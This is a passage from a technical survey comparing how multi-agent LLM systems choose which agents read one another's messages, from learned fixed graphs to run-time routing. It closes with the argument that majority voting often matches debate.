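| Full graph, taking turns | 83.2 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
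| LLM-Debate | 83.7 | 90.2 | 83.8 | 87.0 |
| GPTSwarm | 84.0 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| AgentPrune, starting from full | 84.7 | 95.6 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| G-Designer | 84.5 | 95.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |

AgentPrune learned one graph per benchmark and G-Designer made one per question, yet their averages differ by only 0.1 points. The comparison in *G-Designer* omits AgentPrune. The comparison by Shen and colleagues, which used GPT-4o, is more favourable to designing a graph for each question, with averages of 90.0% for G-Designer and 88.1% for AgentPrune.

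Both methods score well above the fixed graphs on GSM8K, but the cause is uncertain. This version of AgentPrune starts with full connections both within and between rounds, while each fixed design in the table has only one of the two. Zhang and colleagues don't give a score for the combined graph before pruning, so part of the gain could come from starting with both kinds of connection. *G-Designer* also reports 95.5% on GSM8K for PHP, a simpler method that passes earlier answers back to the model as hints.

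### EIB-Learner: blending a sparse and a dense view

Shen and colleagues' EIB-Learner runs two graph neural networks on the same agents to predict which agents should have many connections and which should have few. One network passes information along a chain, to simulate how a sparse graph limits the spread of errors, and the other over a fully connected graph, to simulate how good ideas spread. Each network gives every possible connection a score between 0 and 1.

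A third, smaller network takes in the question and decides how much each view should count:

M = α_dense M_dense + α_sparse M_sparse

The two α values add up to 1. Suppose a connection scores 0.9 in the dense view and 0.3 in the sparse view. If the network sets α_dense to 0.75 for a given question, the blended score is 0.75, and the system includes the connection three times in four. If α_dense is 0.25, the score falls to 0.45.

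EIB-Learner trains on 40 or 60 questions per benchmark, again with rewards for right answers. With GPT-4o, it averaged 91.4% over the six benchmarks, 1.3 points more than G-Designer. Removing the dense view lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 95.2% to 91.1%, while removing the sparse view lowered it only to 93.5%, so the dense view contributed more, even though Shen and colleagues present moderate sparsity as the ideal. Adding the two views without weighting them by question gave 92.8%.

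The method has trouble representing one-sided relationships. It scores a pair of agents by multiplying their two lists of numbers together, so A reading B always gets the same score as B reading A. Something else, such as the speaking order, has to determine the direction. AgentPrune's critic, which reads many agents and sends to few, would be hard to represent with these scores alone.

### Graph-GRPO: crediting the right connection

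All the methods so far learn from whether the group answered correctly. But nearly all graphs succeed on easy questions, even those with useless connections, and nearly all fail on very hard questions, even those with good connections. *Graph-GRPO* identifies this as the main weakness of training with REINFORCE, because a reward for the whole graph credits every connection in it equally.

The criticism is partly right. In the standard update, a success also lowers the probability of the connections that the graph lacked, so on easy questions the changes average out, as in the crossword example. They add noise but don't raise the probability of every connection. However, Zhang and colleagues' published formula for a graph's probability includes only the connections that are present. If AgentPrune's code follows that formula, every success raises the weight of every connection in the graph,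 useful or not.

Graph-GRPO draws 16 graphs for the same question and compares connections within that group. For each connection, it calculates the share S of graphs containing it that gave the right answer. It then subtracts the average of these shares and divides by their standard deviation:

Aᵢⱼ = (Sᵢⱼ − μ) / σ

Training makes connections with a positive A more likely and connections with a negative A less likely. Suppose one connection appears in eight graphs, seven of which succeed, and another appears in eight others, five of which succeed. Their success shares are 0.875 and 0.625. If these were the only two connections, their A values would be +1 and −1. If all 16 graphs had succeeded, both shares would be 1, both A values would be zero, and training on this question would not change either connection's probability. But with only eight graphs per connection, each share has a standard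 error of about 0.15, so a gap of 0.25 can easily be luck.

Graph-GRPO averaged 92.5% on the six benchmarks, compared with 91.4% for EIB-Learner. But the paper says it used GPT-3.5-Turbo, and it copies the scores of rival methods from Shen and colleagues, who say they used GPT-4o. If both statements are correct, the comparison mixes two models. The paper's internal test is more informative. Giving every connection in a graph the same credit, while keeping the comparison within the group, lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on MMLU, 1.7 on GSM8K and 2.2 on HumanEval. All three drops are consistent with the argument, though the HumanEval difference is only about four of 164 problems.

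The remedy doesn't train the system to send fewer messages, because a right answer earns the same reward whether the agents exchanged three messages or thirty. Easy questions that every graph solves no longer affect training, although advocates of per-task design expect to save the most on these questions. *Graph-GRPO* reports that its graphs still end up sparse, even though its reward doesn't directly favor sparsity, and that their token use is close to AgentPrune's.

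### Building the graph piece by piece

Most of these methods start with a fixed set of agents and decide how to connect them. According to *GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), ARG-Designer dropped this restriction in 2025 by building the graph from nothing. It adds one agent at a time, assigning each a role and connecting it to the agents already there.

Chen and colleagues argue that building a graph agent by agent loses sight of the overall plan. Complex work often needs a tight team, such as one agent to break down the problem, one to solve it and one to check the result, and a series of separate decisions may never assemble that team. GoAgent therefore adds whole groups. A language model first proposes a pool of groups, for example 16, each with a name, an area of expertise, a list of roles and a fixed internal layout. A code-debugging group might pass work from a reviewer to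 a syntax checker and then to a logic validator. For each question, a trained network picks a group, decides which earlier groups should send it their output, and repeats this until it chooses to stop. In symbols, the probability of a graph is

P(G | Q) = Πᵢ P(Mᵢ | G₍<ᵢ₎, Q) Πⱼ₍<ᵢ₎ P(eⱼᵢ | Mᵢ, G₍<ᵢ₎, Q)

where Mᵢ is the i-th group, G₍<ᵢ₎ is the graph built before it, and eⱼᵢ is the connection from group j to group i.

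GoAgent also learns differently. For each training question, Chen and colleagues try many graphs, keep those that produce the right answer, and select the ones with the fewest groups and connections. The network then learns to imitate the selected graphs, so it does learn from easy questions to use fewer groups and connections. But small graphs sometimes succeed by luck. If ten small graphs each have a 30% chance of solving a question, there is a 97% chance that at least one will solve it and become a training example. Running each selected graph several times would reduce the risk of learning from lucky graphs, but require more computation during training.

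GoAgent includes a component that Chen and colleagues describe as filtering noise out of the communication between groups. It compresses the numbers that the network uses to choose the next group or connection, so it affects which graph the network builds. It doesn't shorten the messages that agents read once the graph is running. GoAgent averaged 93.8% on six benchmarks and cut token use by about 17%.

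Other recent work changes what the system learns about collaboration. TopoDIM's graph also specifies the type of exchange for connections, such as feedback or debate. Some researchers transfer topology priors, or expectations about which graphs work well, from one domain to another. Pappu and colleagues have agents learn teamwork strategies, then freeze those strategies before the agents face new problems.

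### Set before anyone has answered

Critics who also favour adaptive graphs object that these methods choose the connections too early. *Graph-GRPO*, which produces one static graph per question, acknowledges this limitation and suggests that adjusting the graph at each turn would suit long dialogues better.

Suppose a generator predicts that the mathematician will be reliable on a question and the programmer will be weak, so it connects the mathematician to everyone and gives the programmer no outgoing connections. In the first round, the mathematician misreads a number, while the programmer runs a short script that gives the right answer. Every other agent then receives the mistake, and none receives the correct answer. Training on more questions might make such cases rarer, but the generator can't predict every mistake from the wording of a question and a list of roles.

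The generator also has to estimate a question's difficulty before the first round, so it can't use the agents' first answers, which would be better evidence and which the agents produce anyway. If all five agents independently reach the same answer, further messages are probably unnecessary, but if they give four different answers, at least one agent needs to read the others' work. AgentPrune's version for long jobs waits for a round or two before it cuts connections, but it cuts only once, so an agent that starts making mistakes later keeps all its remaining connections.

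## The case for changing the graph while agents work

Supporters of run-time topologies want the system to decide who reads whom after the agents give their first answers, and to decide again after every later round. They argue that what an agent needs to read depends on what the other agents have just written. Lu and colleagues give the example of a developer agent that needs a specification before it writes software and needs test cases afterwards. A fixed graph either keeps both connections open the whole time or leaves one out.

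The graph for round t then depends on the question Q and everything the agents have written so far:

Gₜ = f(Q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Here oₜ₋₁ stands for all the agents' outputs in round t − 1. In the earlier example of the mathematician who misreads a number, a run-time system could disconnect the mathematician after round 1 and send the programmer's correct result to everyone. But it would first have to work out which of the two was right without knowing the correct answer. Designers have tried several substitutes for that answer, including rankings by another model, agents' descriptions of what they need, and agents' reported confidence.

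### DyLAN: dropping agents between rounds

An early example is DyLAN, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, built around a network with one layer per time step. This is the unrolled graph under another name. For a question with a short answer, it works as follows:

1. Every agent answers independently.
2. In the next step, each agent reads all the answers from the step before and writes a new one. The system shuffles the answers so that none benefits from its position in the prompt.
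3. At about the third step, a separate model called the ranker reads all the answers and ranks them. The two best-ranked agents continue, and the others take no further part in the question.
4. If more than two thirds of the agents in a layer agree, the system stops and returns their answer. Otherwise it continues for up to four steps and returns the most common answer.

With four agents and no early stopping, DyLAN makes 13 model calls per question: four in each of the first two steps, one for the ranker, and two in each of the last two steps. With early stopping, the average fell to 7.15 calls on MATH and 4.39 on MMLU. If all four agents finish a step before the system compares their answers, DyLAN must have settled at least nine in ten MMLU questions by a vote, before any agent had read another's answer.

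The two-thirds rule comes from research on unreliable computers, which shows that 3p + 1 machines can reach agreement even if p of them are faulty. That result guarantees that the working machines will agree, but not that their answer will be true. Copies of one language model often make the same mistake, and if three out of four make it in the first step, DyLAN stops after that step.

The ranker has a modest effect. Without it, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 33.8% on the 5,000 MATH questions, a drop of about two standard errors. On MMLU it fell from 70.5% to 69.9%, which could easily be chance. A bad ranking can have lasting effects because dropped agents don't return. If only one of the four agents has the right answer and the ranker places it third, neither remaining agent will read that answer in the next step.

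### DyLAN's importance score

DyLAN also picks its team in advance, using a trial run with a larger group of candidates. During the trial, each agent rates the answers it reads from 1 to 5, and the system scales each agent's ratings so that they add up to 1. It then works backwards from the last layer. For questions with definite answers, the agents that gave the final answer share the credit for it equally. Each earlier answer earns credit according to

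Iₜ₋₁,ᵢ = Σⱼ Iₜ,ⱼ wₜ₋₁,ᵢ,ⱼ

where Iₜ,ⱼ is the credit of agent j at step t, and wₜ₋₁,ᵢ,ⱼ is the scaled rating that j gave to agent i's previous answer. An agent's importance score is its total credit over all the steps.

Suppose agents A, B and C work through two layers, and in the last layer A and B give the same answer while C gives a different one. A and B each get 0.5 credit for that layer, and C gets 0. If A rated the first-layer answers from A, B and C as 5, 3 and 2, the scaled ratings are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If B rated them 4, 4 and 2, the scaled ratings are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. For the first layer, A then gets 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45 credit, B gets 0.35 and C gets 0.20. The totals are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.20, so a team of two would keep A and B. C's ratings do not affect the totals because C got no credit in the last layer.

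The score can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so it is easy to apply to a new task. But agents score higher when they agree with the group, so C would still be dropped if A and B were both wrong.

On HumanEval, DyLAN scored 82.9% with GPT-3.5, compared with 73.2% for a single call, and used an average of 16.85 calls per problem. Current models have surpassed these scores, but the breakdown is still useful. All twelve candidate agents working together scored 76.2%, and narrowing them to four programmers and four reviewers raised the score to 82.9%. So 6.7 of the 9.7 points gained came from choosing the team in advance, which is a per-task decision. The remaining 3.0 points may be partly due to the code interpreter that DyLAN's agents could use, as well as to the changing graph.

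The figure of 16.85 calls per problem excludes the trial, which Liu and colleagues ran on the whole benchmark at about 23 calls per problem. Including it brings the total to about 40. A trial on a tenth of the problems would add only about two calls per problem, and the team it produced scored 82.3%.

### SMoA and Attention-MoA: fewer drafts and earlier endings

*SMoA* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) adds two controllers to mixture-of-agents so that it can change in a similar way. After each layer, a judge reads all the drafts and passes on only the best k. A moderator reads the same drafts and decides whether to run another layer or have the aggregator write the final reply. With four proposers and k = 2, each model in the next layer reads two drafts instead of four. The judge doesn't reduce the number of drafts written, because every proposer still writes one in every layer that runs.

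One of their examples asks for the probability of drawing two n's in a row, without replacement, from eleven letters of which four are n's. Two models gave the correct answer, 4/11 × 3/10 = 6/55, though one left the multiplication undone. The other two gave 1/15 and 16/21. The judge forwarded the two correct drafts, and the moderator ended the process after one layer.

The next table shows what each controller contributes with Qwen2-72B. MMAU is a set of tasks in mathematics, tool use and programming. In Just-Eval, a model rates open-ended replies out of 5.

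| Version | MMAU (%) | Just-Eval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-agents | 25.95 | 4.91 | 3.25 |
| SMoA | 24.57 | 4.91 | 1.75 |
| SMoA without the judge | 26.37 | 4.90 | 2.11 |
| SMoA without the moderator | 25.43 | 4.92 | 3.70 |

SMoA cut the cost by 46%, and most of the saving came from the moderator. Without it, SMoA cost more than ordinary mixture-of-agents because the judge and the roles assigned to proposers require extra prompts. The judge saved much less and may have lowered accuracy on MMAU. Passing on three drafts instead of two gave 27.85% accuracy at a cost of 1.92, so two may have been too few. Self-consistency with the same model scored 27.67%, higher than standard SMoA or ordinary mixture-of-agents.

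In *Attention-MoA* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), every agent in a layer suggests improvements to every draft, including its own, without a separate moderator. Five agents therefore produce 25 sets of suggestions per layer. Each agent then uses the suggestions to revise its own draft, which ordinary mixture-of-agents doesn't allow. A summarizer merges the revised drafts. From the second layer on, another agent combines the new summary with those from all earlier layers and, in the same output, indicates whether to stop.

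With a limit of five layers, early stopping reduced token use per query by 11%, from about 118,900 to 106,100. It could probably save far more, because the last four layers added less than two points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the system scored 89.5% after one layer and 91.15% after five. But the agent that decides when to stop is not introduced until layer two, so every request goes through at least two layers.

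### DyTopo: matching needs to offers

DyLAN and SMoA decide which agents or drafts stay in the process, but everyone who remains reads the same messages. DyTopo, the system of Lu and colleagues, can send each agent something different. A manager sets a goal for the round, and the system then goes through these steps:

1. Each agent makes one model call. It writes a public message for the manager, a private message for other agents, a short description of what it needs and another of what it can offer.
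2. A small language model converts each description into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system compares every agent's need with every other agent's offer. If the similarity exceeds a threshold τ, the agent making the offer sends its private message to the agent with the need. No agent receives more than three messages per round.
4. Agents read their messages in the next round, with the closest match first.
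5. The manager reads the public messages and either ends the work or sets a new goal.

The similarity of need qᵢ and offer kⱼ is the cosine of the angle between their two lists of numbers:

rᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / (‖qᵢ‖ ‖kⱼ‖)

The similarity equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. With only two numbers per list, a need of (0.6, 0.8) and an offer of (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

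Take a researcher, a developer and a tester working on a function, with τ = 0.5 and invented similarities:

| Need | Researcher offers algorithms | Developer offers draft code | Tester offers test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher: limits on input size | – | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Developer: an efficient method | 0.62 | – | 0.35 |
| Tester: code to check | 0.28 | 0.71 | – |

Two of the six possible arrows have similarities above 0.5, so the researcher's message goes to the developer and the developer's goes to the tester. In the next round, the developer has a method and asks for failing test cases instead. This request's similarity to the tester's offer rises to, say, 0.68, and its similarity to the researcher's offer falls to 0.25. The developer therefore now receives the tester's message instead of the researcher's. With a threshold of 0.3, the first round would have had four arrows.

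In one run on a HumanEval problem about palindromes, the match between the researcher's offer and the developer's need scored 0.52 in the first round. In the second round, the tester asked for the developer's code, and the match between that request and the developer's offer scored 0.77.

Similar wording doesn't always mean that one agent can help another. In the mathematics version, a verifier typically asks for "a detailed solution to verify" and offers "verification of mathematical solutions". If a team had two verifiers, each one's need might match the other's offer, although neither has a solution to send.

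Lu and colleagues tested DyTopo on two programming and two mathematics benchmarks, with four models on each. It had the highest score in all 16 combinations, beating the next best method by 0.9 to 17.1 percentage points. The other methods were a single model, four agents that didn't communicate, AgentScope (a framework with fixed connections) and a graph as sparse as DyTopo's with its connections redrawn at random each round. DyTopo beat the random graph, which uses roughly the same number of messages, by 10 points on average.

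DyTopo's advantage will probably be smaller in practice, for two reasons. The mathematics tests seem to have had only 70 problems each, so each problem is worth 1.4 points. The threshold τ also appears to have been chosen using the same questions that produced the scores. With the model MiMo-V2-Flash, DyTopo's reported 49.8% on competition programming problems matches its best result among nine thresholds, at τ = 0.3. At τ = 0.4 it scored 47.4%, below AgentScope's 48.4%. At τ = 0.9, which stops almost all messages, it scored 34.5%, below the 41.2% the model scored alone.

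The paper gives token counts for HumanEval with the same model:

| Method | Rounds | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 86.6 | 635 |
| Four agents without exchange | 1 | 88.4 | 2,835 |
| Random graph | 5 | 88.2 | 15,783 |
| AgentScope | 5 | 90.2 | 19,520 |
| DyTopo | 2.6 | 92.1 | 9,453 |

DyTopo used about half as many tokens as AgentScope, but only because its manager could stop early, while the two systems above it in the table always ran for five rounds. Per round, DyTopo used about 3,600 tokens and the random graph about 3,200. The paper lists five agents for DyTopo and four for the random graph, which may explain the difference. A fixed or random graph might have used just as few tokens if it had the same manager and could stop early. Compared with a single model, DyTopo solved nine more of the 164 problems and used 15 times as many tokens.

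### Agent Q-Mix: six ways to communicate

In DyTopo, agents describe themselves and a formula determines the connections between them. In *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small trained network picks one of six actions for each agent at the start of every round, and the actions together form the graph.

| Action | Arrows it creates |
|---|---|
| Work alone | none |
| Broadcast | to every other agent |
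| Query | to one chosen agent |
| Gather | from every other agent |
| Verify | to the next agent in line |
| Debate | to and from one partner |

Suppose agent A broadcasts, B works alone and C gathers. A's action creates arrows to B and C, and C's creates arrows from A and B. If the system combines these, the graph is A→B, A→C and B→C, so C reads B's work even though B chose to work alone. Agents write in the order the arrows set, so A goes first and C last. A debate between two agents has no such order because each reads the other, so the system needs another rule to decide who writes first.

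The network estimates the value of each action from the question, the agent's identity, the current graph, the earlier rounds and the tokens used so far. Training has to divide the credit for a team's result among its members. Jiang and colleagues use a method from 2018 called QMIX, which combines the agents' individual values Qᵢ into a team value Q_tot with the restriction that

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0

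for every agent. Raising one agent's value can then never lower the team's. Suppose A's values are 0.7 for broadcasting and 0.4 for working alone, B's are 0.6 for gathering and 0.5 for working alone, and the team value is 2Q_A + Q_B. The best pair is broadcasting and gathering, with a team value of 2.0, and each agent finds its half by picking its own highest value. The system therefore doesn't have to compare all 216 combinations that three agents can form. The drawback is that an agent's order of preference can't depend on what another agent picks in the same round, although broadcasting is surely less useful to a partner that is already gathering.

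Unlike GPTSwarm, AgentPrune and G-Designer, Agent Q-Mix includes token use in its reward:

R = w_acc · accuracy − w_tok · min(tokens / 10,000, 1)

For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the weights are 1.25 and 0.10. A correct answer earns 1.23 if it took 2,000 tokens and 1.15 if it took 10,000 or more. Using 10,000 tokens instead of almost none is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 8 percentage points. Tokens beyond 10,000 add no further penalty.

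Jiang and colleagues trained a separate network for programming, general reasoning and mathematics, each on 15 questions for 50 episodes. An episode has two or three rounds, so each network learned from 100 to 150 combinations of actions, fewer than the 216 possible in a single round. This is very little training, though a network can still learn something because the agents share it and what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

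Over seven benchmarks, Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.7% with GPT-OSS-120B. AutoGen averaged 68.6%, and the best of six adaptive methods, which generates graphs with a diffusion model, averaged 60.4%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Agent Q-Mix averaged 66.9% and the strongest rival, Microsoft's Agent Framework, averaged 64.9%. The benchmarks count equally in these averages, although three of the mathematics competitions have only 30 problems each, so a ten-point difference on one of them is three problems. Agent Q-Mix led by that margin on HMMT, and AutoGen led by the same margin on AIME 2026. Scores on the seven main benchmarks are medians of three runs, which reduces the effect of variation between runs but not the uncertainty from using so few problems. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, Agent Q-Mix scored 20.8% and two commercial frameworks scored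 19.2%, a difference of four questions.

On 70 MMLU-Pro questions, Agent Q-Mix used 112,000 tokens in total, while most other multi-agent systems used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. On the 100 problems of Beyond-AIME, it used 708,000, compared with 1.00 to 2.68 million for other methods. The MMLU-Pro count is so low that it may leave out some of the text. It averages 1,600 tokens per question, or about 230 for each of the seven calls (three agents over two rounds, plus a final decision), including the question and its answer options.

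The trained networks mostly selected broadcasting for mathematics and often selected working alone for programming problems the model could already solve. Since each subject has its own network, a designer might get much of the same benefit without run-time decisions by using a full graph for mathematics and no exchange for easy programming problems.

DyTopo and Agent Q-Mix also differ on when agents should communicate most. In DyTopo's example, the graph starts dense and thins out as the work nears its end. Agent Q-Mix typically starts with few connections and adds more in later rounds, so that agents form their own views first. Both patterns sound reasonable, but neither paper tests its pattern against the reverse.

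### Rewiring by behaviour, trust and disagreement

Other systems keep the idea of choosing connections every round but use different signals.

*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) is designed for groups in which an agent may become unreliable partway through. After every round, a trained network updates a record of each agent from its latest output, its neighbours' outputs and the differences between them. From this record it calculates a potential cᵢ between 0 and 1. The system removes agents with very low potentials, then ranks the possible connections between the rest by the product cᵢcⱼ. It adds connections from the top of the ranking, skipping any that would close a loop or exceed an agent's connection limit. With potentials of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the products are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.24, so the first two agents connect before either connects to the third. The system also selects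 whose answers count in the final decision. Training rewards correct final answers.

DySCo needs no training of that kind. Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, give each possible connection from agent j to agent i a score:

sᵢⱼ = αTⱼ + βcⱼ + γDᵢⱼ + δHᵢⱼ − ηLⱼ

T is the trust that j has built up, c its current confidence, D how far the two agents disagree, H how relevant j's role is to i's, and L the number of tokens in j's message. The Greek letters are weights that the designer sets. Each agent then receives messages from the k agents with the highest scores. For a programmer, a tester might score highly because its role is relevant, and a dissenting agent because it disagrees. The discussion ends when the answers stop changing.

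The weak point in this formula is trust, which an agent gains partly from a checker's score and partly from agreeing with the majority. If one agent is right and five share a mistake, the agreement term lowers trust in the correct agent. The disagreement term makes the others more likely to read its answer, so whether they do depends on the weights.

*PEAR* changes which agent occupies which position in the graph, based mainly on confidence and disagreement. Each agent rates its confidence from 1 to 5. The system favours sending critiques from confident agents to unsure ones that hold a different answer, and avoids sending them from agents with low confidence. The graph's shape stays the same, and every agent receives the same number of critiques.

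The system also records how often other agents accept each agent's critiques, and tends to give fewer readers to agents whose critiques are often accepted. This is a sensible precaution because Bause and colleagues found that influence depends more on confidence than on being right. But it applies equally to an agent that persuades others because its answers are correct. The paper reports gains of up to 9.0 percentage points over the strongest fixed debate, across four benchmarks and six models.

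### Lead agents that create helpers

Some deployed systems change their graphs more radically by adding agents during the work. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one. A lead agent reads the user's request, plans the research and creates several helpers, each with its own instructions. The helpers search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then decides whether to create more helpers or write the answer.

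The resulting graph is a star that grows as the lead agent adds helpers. In the academic systems above, a designer or an earlier selection step supplies the agents, and the router decides which of them communicate. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent decides how many agents exist and what each works on. The connections follow a simple rule in which helpers report to the lead agent and don't read one another's work. Because the helpers work on different parts of the request, voting on their answers would make no sense.

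On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent with helpers did 90.2% better than a single agent using the same model as the lead. The comparison used 2025 models and doesn't separate the effect of the structure from that of using more tokens. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Early versions sometimes created 50 helpers for a simple question, so the developers limited the lead agent's run-time choice by writing guidelines into its prompt on how many helpers to use for a request. The lead agent also had to wait for each batch of helpers to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked.

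### What run-time control costs

Rankers, judges and managers add model calls, and most of them read every agent's output. If a group already has few connections, a controller that reads everything can use more tokens than it saves by removing messages.

Personalised critiques also add calls. With six agents and two senders for each, DySCo makes 18 calls per round, 12 for critiques and 6 for revised answers, compared with 6 in a full debate. Each sender reads the target's answer before writing a critique, and the target then reads the critique, so agents read 24 messages per round. That is not far below the 30 in a full debate, although DySCo keeps its critiques short.

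Agent Q-Mix and TodyComm also need training questions with known answers. Training Agent Q-Mix takes under an hour per subject, but a designer who changes the team or moves to a new kind of task may have to retrain it.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that DyTopo can misroute messages and spread errors when agents' descriptions are misleading. Its matching formula compares agents' descriptions of their work, not the work itself. A developer agent that offers "complete, tested code" will attract readers even if the code fails. A mistaken agent with high confidence has the same effect in PEAR. Rankers and judges do read the answers, but they may use the same model as the agents and accept the same errors.

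The router also slows the system, because it can't choose connections until all the agents have finished a round. DyTopo took 22.3 seconds per HumanEval problem, compared with 6.7 seconds for four agents that didn't communicate and 1.5 seconds for one model.

Finally, changing the graph makes it harder to predict how much compute a problem will use. A fixed debate among four agents over four rounds always takes 16 calls, while the version of DyLAN that averaged 4.39 calls on MMLU can take up to 13. DyTopo averaged 2.6 rounds on HumanEval but has a limit of ten, and a developer can't tell in advance which problems will reach it. At about 3,600 tokens per round, a problem that did would use around 36,000 tokens, nearly four times the average.

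## The case that exchange between agents adds little

Some researchers think that most of the improvement in a debate comes from collecting several answers, which a vote does without any exchange. On this view the choice of graph matters little, whereas designers who adapt the graph assume that agents gain something by reading one another. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) makes the fullest case for the view, with experiments on seven benchmarks and a theorem that explains why debate might not help.

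### Debates against a vote on the first answers

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. They tried a full graph, a sparse graph and a centralized design in which one agent combines the others' answers in each round. For the vote, they counted the answers the agents gave before any exchange, so it always took less computation than the debate. The benchmarks were arithmetic, GSM8K, two MMLU subjects (professional medicine and formal logic), CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text) and HH-RLHF (choosing the more helpful or harmless of two replies).

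| Method | Qwen, average of seven (%) | Llama, average of seven (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Full graph, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Full graph, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse graph, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Sparse graph, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Centralized, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Centralized, 5 rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |
| Majority vote | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Voting has the highest average for both models. The full and sparse graphs score within about a point of each other, which fits the view that the graph matters little. But the centralized design scores much lower, so a poor structure can still hurt performance.

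Whether exchange between agents appears to help depends on the baseline. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) averaged the results over both models and got 67.0% for one agent, 71.5% for a two-round debate on the full graph and 74.7% for the vote. Debate therefore gained 4.5 points over one agent, but the vote gained 7.7. Among nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and could also be compared with repeated sampling. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system did not beat repeated sampling. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that repeated sampling consistently beat agent-based methods on a fixed budget.

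The vote's lead in the Qwen experiments comes mostly from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the two-round debate on the full graph scored 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote led even without arithmetic, by 69.7% to 67.2%. With three GPT-4 agents on four of these benchmarks, the vote and a one-round debate were never more than a point apart. So a vote usually does about as well as a debate and sometimes far better, with less computation.

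Du and colleagues had instead found that debate beat voting on arithmetic and GSM8K, perhaps partly because of the software that extracted answers from the agents' text. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' extraction method on GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Agents that read one another's answers may also copy the layout, which makes the answers easier for simple software to find.

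### Why the expected chance of a correct answer stays the same

Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a list of positive numbers, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᴷ⁾, one for each of K possible answers, with answer 1 being correct. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. (In the full model, the agent first draws its probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution, but they average out to these shares.) In each round, the agent counts the answers it reads, including its own previous one, and adds the counts to its list:

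αᵢ,ₜ = αᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + cᵢ,ₜ

Exchange between agents works like Pólya's urn, a problem in probability. Each answer adds a ball of its own colour to the urn, and the next answer is drawn at random from the urn.

Let pᵢ be agent i's belief in the correct answer, Sᵢ the total of its list, and n the number of answers it reads. The expected number of correct answers among them is the sum of their authors' beliefs. If those authors' average belief equals pᵢ, the sum is npᵢ. The agent's list already has pᵢSᵢ on the correct answer, so its expected new belief is

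(pᵢSᵢ + npᵢ) / (Sᵢ + n) = pᵢ

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which may rise or fall with each bet but on average stays the same.

Suppose five identical agents on a full graph answer a yes-or-no question. Each starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, which gives it a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. All five then count the same five answers.

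| Correct answers among the five | Chance | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.8 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 0.6, so the debate gains nothing over one agent. A vote on the first answers is right whenever at least three agents are right, which happens 68.3% of the time, about eight points more often than one agent is right. Voting after the exchange is right 66.7% of the time, slightly less often than voting before it, because the agents have all updated on the same five answers and now tend to be right or wrong together.

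Choi and colleagues also prove that a large enough vote will almost certainly be right if each agent is more likely to give the correct answer than any other, even when the probability of the correct answer is well below one half. Their general guarantee requires more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of options and Δ is the difference in probability between the correct answer and the runner-up. With four options and a difference of ten percentage points, that is more than 400 agents, so the case for voting in groups of five rests on the experiments.

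### What the theorem implies about graphs

The proof's condition, that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, holds for identical agents on a full graph but can fail on a sparse one. In one example, four agents, A to D, sit on a two-way ring, and each starts with a weight of 1 on the right answer and 1 on all other answers combined. If only A answers correctly, then A, B and D each count one correct answer out of three, including their own, and their beliefs become 0.4. C doesn't read A, so its belief falls to 0.2. In the next round, C's expected belief rises to 0.25 because it reads B and D, while theirs fall to 0.375 because they read C. The group's expected average stays at 0.35.

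More generally, the same algebra shows that if all agents start with the same belief, each one's expected accuracy, calculated before the debate, stays at its starting value on any fixed graph. This is because every update is a weighted average of beliefs that all have this same expected value. Redrawing the connections at random doesn't change the result. In this model, the choice of fixed graph therefore can't raise the average accuracy of identical agents, although it does affect how alike their answers become.

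The theorem does not apply to a graph that changes in response to the agents' answers, because the routing could favour agents that happen to be right. It also does not apply to a mixed team, where letting more agents read a better agent's output raises the others' accuracy. The theorem is therefore a reason not to search for the ideal fixed graph for copies of one model, but it does not rule out gains from systems such as DyTopo and PEAR.

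### How closely real debates follow the model

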